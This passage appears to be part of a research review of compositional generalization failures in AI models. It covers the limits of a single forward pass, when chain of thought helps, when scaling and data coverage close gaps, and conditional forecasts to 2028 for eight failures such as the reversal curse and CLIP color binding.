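
| Explanation | More parameters | More data of the same kind | Reasoning training | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Little effect while combinations are missing | Helps only if it adds missing combinations | Helps if the practice problems include them | Little effect |
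| Objective | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the reward depends on the ability | Closes the gap |
| Serial steps | More layers help somewhat, wider layers don't | Little effect | Helps most on long tasks | Can't raise the limit of one pass |
| Access | Model stores more, but recalls it no more easily | Helps if facts appear in more contexts | Helps even on one-step questions | Helps if it trains recall |

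### How much one forward pass can do

A forward pass can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Some gates take a majority vote over their inputs, which lets the circuit count.

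William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer's forward pass can't compute anything outside TC⁰, assuming that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, when they write a polynomial number of steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, a general model of a computer, if the number of written steps is unbounded.

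In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks inside and outside this limit. One task amounts to moving a clock's minute hand by a series of given distances. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so a network can add them all at once. Another amounts to repeatedly rotating a solid object that has 60 orientations. The order of the rotations matters, and nobody knows how to find the final orientation with a fixed number of layers for a series of any length. If a standard but unproven assumption about circuits is true, no such method exists.

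Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right on series of up to 128 rotations, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give. They also trained networks to track the object without writing anything, with feedback after every rotation:

| Layers | Rotations tracked in one pass |
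|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

More layers therefore raise the limit but don't remove it. A network can also fail well below its limit. Networks trained to write the orientation only after every few rotations did no better than guessing, even though the four-layer network could track about 30 rotations in one pass when it got feedback on each. They had enough layers, so training must have failed to find the method.

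The same distinction matters for long multiplication. Multiplication lies inside TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule out doing it in one pass. This is consistent with the two-layer network's success on four-digit products.

He and colleagues also gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%. The models needed written steps for this task, but even with them their answers were not reliable.

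One experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, erased the reasoning chains of four open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and forced them to answer immediately. Every model's accuracy fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. The remaining accuracy ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest in the largest model. Larger models therefore solved more problems in one pass, but the share that depended on the chain did not shrink. Models of the same size may be able to learn to solve more problems in one pass than these models did when interrupted.

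### Where written steps help

If written steps help mainly by adding sequential computation, they should help most on tasks with many dependent steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) drew 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. It added 12.3 points in math and 6.9 in logic. Across all other tasks, the average rose by only 0.7 points, from 56.1 to 56.8.

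Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. On the MMLU exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. That figure probably overstates how well the question alone predicts the gain, because an equals sign in the response shows that the model is already calculating.

Sprague and colleagues then tested planning separately from execution. A model first turned a math problem into a short program, or a logic problem into formulas. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to software to run. Most of the benefit of chain of thought came from working through the plan in writing, rather than from having one, and running it in software usually worked better still. This fits the serial-steps explanation, because the models could often work out what to do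 but needed the written steps to do it.

MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, is an apparent exception. Its steps depend on one another, yet chain of thought brought no overall gain. One possible reason is that a model can do a few steps in a single pass. The small networks in the rotation task could track eight or more steps, so a large model should have enough layers for two or three facts. If so, a shortage of layers can't be the main reason models fail to combine two facts. Written steps may instead help models combine them by triggering recall of the second fact.

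Sprague and colleagues tested only prompting, on models available in 2024. Reasoning training has since improved recall of single facts, as with GPT-5 on Wikipedia questions. The near-zero gain they found outside math and logic may therefore not apply to newer models.

### When more parameters and data are enough

The exposure explanation doesn't require a model to see every combination. Redhardt, Akram and Schug tested how many it needs in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They built tasks by combining a few modules from a fixed set. In the main experiments, each module was a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables gave the weights of a small network that defined the task. A second network learned from some combinations and then had to reproduce the outputs of others.

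With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on unseen combinations, and many reached almost perfect scores. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every combination would take exponentially more capacity. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this more compact solution.

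Scaling worked only when every module appeared in training and the training combinations connected the modules to one another. Suppose training combines A, B and C only with each other, and D, E and F only with each other. Every module appears, but the data don't determine what A and D do together. Networks generalized worse when the training data were disconnected in this way or when some modules were rare, but not when a few modules were very common.

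Two image studies support the emphasis on coverage. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data, not just its amount. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable improvement on new combinations of visual operations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Those models all trained on 100,000 examples, which may have been too few for the larger ones to benefit.

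Redhardt and colleagues used simple networks and artificial tasks for which they knew all the modules, whereas nobody has a complete list of the modules in ordinary text. Their result shows that scale can be enough to close the gap when the training data covers the modules well, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular collection of web pages does.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, found that larger models can do worse at inferring new facts. They trained models from scratch on facts stored as pairs of entities and a relation, such as who is whose father. The models then had to choose the right answer from ten options for facts that they could infer, such as who is whose grandfather. After long training, performance improved with size up to a point and then declined. (The loss curve is U-shaped, but because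 a lower loss is better, this is the opposite of U-shaped scaling.)

The decline came from overfitting. The larger models kept getting better at predicting their training facts while getting worse at inferring new ones. When Wang and colleagues compared the models at their best points in training, the larger ones could match the smallest model that achieved the best result, but they did not beat it.

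Repetition probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of Redhardt and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' real-world collection had 310,116 facts, so 10,000 training steps at 1,024 facts per step amount to about 33 passes through it. Redhardt and colleagues instead drew fresh examples throughout training. Developers of large language models usually train on most text only about once, so this kind of overfitting is a smaller risk for them than for someone who fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small dataset.

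Wang and colleagues also estimate that the smallest sufficient model needs about 124 parameters for each bit of complexity in the network of facts, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Earlier work estimated that models can memorize about 2 bits per parameter. The two estimates measure information differently, so their ratio doesn't show how much harder inference is than memorization.

Making a model larger also doesn't remove misleading patterns from its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant with public training data. About 250 training examples taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, reduced the error.

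Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Murray and colleagues tested these models for three other accidental patterns, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three sizes had learned the patterns, and the smallest followed them most consistently. In a separate comparison of training stages, reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened such patterns, but generally did not remove them.

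Three patterns are a small sample, but they fit the coverage conditions. If a question format always appears with a denial, the data contain no examples that would teach the model to separate the two, and adding parameters doesn't supply them. Such patterns can also create a generalization gap. When Murray and colleagues reformatted logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, was hardly affected.

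Larger models in a family may make fewer errors but of much the same kinds. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared math mistakes in Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found similar proportions of each type. However, a language model classified the mistakes, so part of the similarity may come from how that model labels them.

### The explanations and the eight cases

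In the table below, "fits" means that the explanation matches the main results, "partly" means that it accounts for only some of them, and "fails" means that a clear result contradicts the claim that it is the main cause.

| Case | Exposure | Objective | Serial steps | Access | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rules or wording | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly | Partly |
| ARC-AGI puzzles | Partly | Fits | Fits | Untested | Partly |
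| Long multiplication and long tasks | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| Reversal curse | Fits | Fits | Fails | Partly | Fails |
| Two facts without written steps | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Negation and quantifiers | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| Swapped colors in CLIP-style models | Partly | Partly | Fails | Fits | Partly |
| Binding and counting in generative models | Partly | Untested | Fits | Partly | Partly |

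The serial-steps explanation fails in three cases. GPT-4 failed at base-9 addition even when it wrote out the steps, and worked examples helped it without shortening the calculation. Reversing a fact takes only one lookup, and models do it easily in a single pass when the fact is in the prompt. In CLIP, simple classifiers could recover which color went with which object from the vectors of two-object scenes, so the encoder had already done the necessary computation, although this may not hold for scenes with more objects.

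Models made mistakes in the running-total experiment even though the prompt supplied everything they needed, so difficulty recalling information doesn't explain failures on long tasks. It doesn't explain failures on negation either, because the model recalls the fact but fails to exclude it.

Flawed measurement does not explain the reversal curse, because the probability of the right name, a more sensitive measure than exact answers, also showed no progress. In every other case, flawed tests distort part of the gap. For example, sampling noise may explain many of the small drops in accuracy when the names in math problems are changed, but not the large drops when an irrelevant clause is added.

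The exposure explanation never fails outright, partly because it is hard to refute. When a developer keeps its training data private, anyone can attribute a failure to missing examples and a success to undisclosed ones. Controlled experiments test the explanation more strictly. NegCLIP trained on captions with swapped words but hardly improved on CompoSET's swapped colors. However, those captions had no matching edited images, so a defender of the explanation could still say that half of the needed contrast was missing.

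Two explanations can also fit the same result. Reasoning training greatly improved scores on ARC-AGI, but it changed both the training objective and the amount of computation per answer, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

### Shared causes and real rivals

Explanations based on exposure and on the training objective often describe the same cause at different levels. A model learns only from the loss on its training examples, so it doesn't learn an ability that has no effect on that loss. Adding reversed text to the data and switching to a masked objective both counter the reversal curse by training the model in the missing direction. The two explanations differ only when the data contain the needed information but the objective doesn't reward using it. For example, many captions specify which object is red, but CLIP can usually match captions to images without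 that information.

Missing exposure can cause an access problem inside the model. In the two-fact experiments, the upper layers couldn't look up certain facts because training lacked examples that used those facts in the second step.

The serial-steps explanation is a serious alternative to these three. It implies that no change in training will help a network of the same depth unless the network can write out its steps or run its layers again. But failures caused by too few examples can look like failures caused by too few layers. The data needed for latent composition grow exponentially with difficulty, as *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also reports, so a model may run out of useful examples long before it reaches the limit of its layers.

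Among the real rivals, serial steps and access are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that written reasoning will help and that extra parameters will help less. A controlled test could separate them:

1. Train networks with 4, 8 and 16 layers on invented facts that link together into chains. Include each fact on its own, and as both an earlier and a later step in some combinations, so that missing exposure can't explain a failure.
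2. Ask for the last entity in new chains of one to eight links, without letting the network write any steps.
3. Repeat the questions with the necessary facts in the prompt, in random order.

If access is the problem, putting the facts in the prompt should help even with short chains. If serial steps are the problem, accuracy should drop at about the same chain length with or without the facts in the prompt, and networks with more layers should handle longer chains in both conditions. Searching the prompt may use some layers, so a small difference between the conditions would not show which problem is responsible. If both problems are present, the facts in the prompt would help with short chains but stop helping once the chains became too long for the network's layers.

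## Which failures future systems are likely to show

Later models have overcome some AI failures that skeptics called fundamental, while optimists have expected fixes years too early.

### Past forecasts and how they turned out

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not draw "a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid on the right". The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix such problems, as he recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). A commenter named Vitor replied that truly solving them "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. Vitor offered a bet, which Alexander accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022).

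Under the terms listed by Surge AI, a company that has people evaluate AI models, a model had to draw at least three of five scenes correctly by June 1, 2025, with ten tries at each. One scene, in the style of stained glass, showed a woman in a library with a raven holding a key on her shoulder.

Alexander claimed victory after three months with pictures from Google's Imagen, but the claim was rejected in an independent evaluation. In December 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a model would win the bet in 2023. The 85 forecasters who responded put the chance at 90%, but no model won it that year. In January 2024, Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 could draw two of the five scenes and Midjourney none. GPT-4o met the terms in June 2025, according to Alexander. He won the bet, but the fix took three years rather than a few months.

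The terms of the bet were lenient. A model with a 20% chance of drawing a scene correctly has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. With the same 20% chance on all five scenes, it would win the bet 99% of the time. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality.

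The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested image generators by asking for a horse riding an astronaut, which DALL-E 2 tended to confuse with an astronaut riding a horse. When he later tried the test on Google's Gemini, he got one correct picture in three and concluded in *It's like déjà vu all over again* that compositionality had not improved. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture shows that the model can draw the scene, but not how reliably it can do so.

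Experts surveyed about AI progress have mostly underestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert seems to underestimate progress substantially, as it had found earlier on three other benchmarks.

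The programming result is weak evidence because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the post points out that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

*Inverse Scaling* predicted in 2023 that larger models would probably keep getting worse at resisting prompt injection, instructions planted in the text a model is processing. If a developer trained a large model specifically to resist such instructions, its success would not refute this prediction, which is about size. Similarly, the outcome of the image bet doesn't show what fixed the errors. Surge AI says Alexander argued that more data and computation would fix them, but any image model could win the bet.

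### Extending a scaling curve

The simplest forecasting method fits a curve to the scores of small models and extends it to larger ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this is justified by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. The curve was

y = a·exp(cx) + b,

where x is the model's prediction error on held-out text, y is its score on the task, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow such a curve. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy.

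Results on the same task can also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in prediction error.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined which scoring steps make multiple-choice results harder to predict from training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the correlation was that strong for only 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened it further.

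Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a four-option question. It answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 50%. Shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because they matter only when one of those options can overtake the right answer. A generalization gap can be even harder to predict, because it is the difference between two accuracy scores.

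Extrapolating from the falling part of a U-shaped curve gives the wrong prediction for larger models. In the invented NeQA example, the three smallest models scored 50%, 34% and 26% on negated questions. A straight line through those scores predicts about 13% for the next model and 1% for the one after, but the example gives them 59% and 92%. A more flexible curve wouldn't help, because the falling scores mostly reflect the models' growing knowledge and contain little information about when a larger model will start to act on "not". Extrapolation would also have failed on at least six of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, because scores on those six turned upward when Wei and colleagues tested larger models.

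Average performance can stay flat as models grow if they improve on some questions and get worse on others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty on tasks where performance had jumped suddenly. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose steadily. A forecaster should therefore plot the groups separately. For negation, it would also help to measure separately whether a model knows the fact and how it responds to "not".

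### Predicting from a few underlying abilities

Another method predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, math, programming and other skills. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They predict performance on a further task with

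log-odds of success ≈ α + β·S,

where S lists the model's values on the three factors, β gives the weight of each factor for that task, and α reflects how easy the task is.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used only weaker models to predict accurately how stronger ones would do on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. Predictions from training compute were much worse. The paper's formulas were published in May 2024, and four months later their predictions also held up on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks.

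Ruan and colleagues did not study generalization gaps, but their formula has a consequence for them. If the familiar task has constants α₁ and β₁ and the changed task has α₂ and β₂, the log-odds gap is

(α₁ − α₂) + (β₁ − β₂)·S.

If both versions depend on the three factors equally, the second term is zero and the log-odds gap stays constant as models improve. The absolute gap can still nearly disappear, so this kind of failure needs only better models, not a special remedy. For example, with a constant log-odds gap of 1.25, a model that scores 99% on the familiar version scores 97% on the changed one.

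The method can't predict a failure that the three factors don't capture. The reversal curse is probably one such failure, because accuracy on invented facts was near zero for both GPT-3 and the much more capable Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two other limits matter for reasoning models. Ruan and colleagues caution that they did not test models that use a lot of computation per answer, and that leaked test questions could distort the results.

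### Learning from small models

Researchers can also test a remedy on small models before paying to train a large one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that training loss scaled regularly in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after they tuned training settings, such as the learning rate, very thoroughly. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable pattern. With 256, they accurately predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any they had used for the fit.

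Further extrapolation was unreliable. Curves fitted to different samples of training runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes.

The method also depends on a link between loss and ability. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but only if they trained on the same data. Small experiments can therefore compare two network designs on fixed data, but they are much less useful for predicting how new data will affect a large model. Many remedies for the eight failures consist of new data, such as reversed facts or more detailed captions. A small experiment can show that such a remedy is possible, but not how much it would help a large model.

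### Forecasts for the eight failures

The forecasts in this table are inferences from the evidence on each failure, not published predictions, and the confidence figures are judgments. Each forecast applies only if its condition is met. The forecasts run to the end of 2028 unless the table gives another period.

| Failure | Condition | Expected outcome | Confidence | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
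| Changed rules or wording | More reasoning training | Newly written distractors still cost leading models at least 10 points on some tasks | 75% | Repeated attempts to write such distractors all cost less than 10 points |
| ARC-AGI puzzles | More reasoning training, with practice on similar puzzles | The best score on the next new format starts below 30% and passes 60% within 18 months | 65% | It starts at 30% or higher, or stays at 60% or lower for 18 months |
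| Long multiplication and long tasks | More reasoning training, no tools | Accuracy falls by at least 10 points between 10-digit and 100-digit products | 65% | A leading model loses less than 10 points |
| Reversal curse | Larger models, same next-token training | After learning invented facts in one order, models answer at most 10% of reversed questions without reasoning | 90% | A model answers more than 10% |
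| Two facts without written steps | Larger models, same next-token training | On invented facts learned separately, models score within 10 points of chance | 75% | A model scores more than 10 points above chance |
| Negation and quantifiers | More reasoning training, reasoning turned on | Leading models repeat the excluded answer on less than 5% of questions that people find clear | 80% | They repeat it on 5% or more |
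| Swapped colors in CLIP-style models | Larger dual encoders, same captions and loss | Encoders pass less than 20% of CompoSET's color swaps | 90% | An encoder passes 20% or more |
| Binding and counting in generative models | More reasoning training on pictures | The error rate falls by a larger share in crowded scenes than in altered pictures of familiar things | 60% | It falls by as much or more in the altered pictures |

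The reversal curse and swapped colors are the failures most likely to appear in future systems, because ordinary training rarely requires a model to learn the missing ability and scaling does not change that training.

The forecast about combining two facts is less certain because Llama 3 8B could combine an invented fact with a real one. A much larger model might learn a more general way to look up a second fact, and researchers have run few controlled tests on leading models.

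Future performance on long tasks depends on how fast errors become rarer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster, chosen for a strong forecasting record, says 2028. At the time of the survey, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate took a human expert 1.5 hours. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, reaching eight hours requires cutting the error rate per step to about a fifth. Similar progress could make 100-digit products routine, which is why confidence in the forecast about them is only 65%.

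The forecast about negation depends on the model reasoning before it replies, because a model that first writes down the excluded answer can check its reply against that answer. Nobody has yet run the paired questions from Yoon and colleagues with reasoning on and off, which limits confidence in this forecast. Inspecting objects one by one may help less with altered pictures, since a model can do that and still report the usual number of stripes.

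New data or a new objective would change two of the forecasts:

- If developers train a language model on new facts in both orders, or with a masked objective that hides whole names, it should answer more than half of the reversed questions (85% confidence). A well-trained model that stays below half would prove this wrong.
- If developers train a dual encoder on edited pictures with matching captions, it should pass more than 30% of color swaps in scenes it has not seen (65% confidence). This would be wrong if training on a large and varied set of such pairs left it at 30% or lower.

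The second forecast is less certain because nobody knows how many pairings one vector can preserve in a crowded scene.

### What could upset these forecasts

Looped models, which run the same layers twice, could close the gap on two-fact questions without written steps, as they did in small experiments. The table's forecast assumes ordinary training, so it would not apply to a leading model built this way.

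Large diffusion language models still show the reversal curse, so switching to diffusion would probably narrow the gap between forward and reverse recall without closing it, unless developers also change what the model has to fill in during training, for example by always hiding whole names.

A more immediate possibility is that developers could write training text to fill known gaps. They can have a model reverse its own training facts, negate ordinary questions or invent new distractors, then train on the results. They can also learn what to add from each published failure. Testing the forecasts therefore requires new test items, and ideally new kinds of change. If a model does well on new items of a published kind but fails on an equally difficult new kind, its developers have probably fixed the published failure but not the underlying weakness.

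Tools can hide a failure. A model that runs code can multiply 100-digit numbers correctly even if it can't carry out the steps itself, and one with a search engine can find the answer to a reversed question. For many users this is as good as a fix. But the failure can return when the tool is unavailable or when the model doesn't realize it needs one, for example when a reversed fact is one small step in a longer argument. Testing the same model with and without tools would show whether the failure remains.
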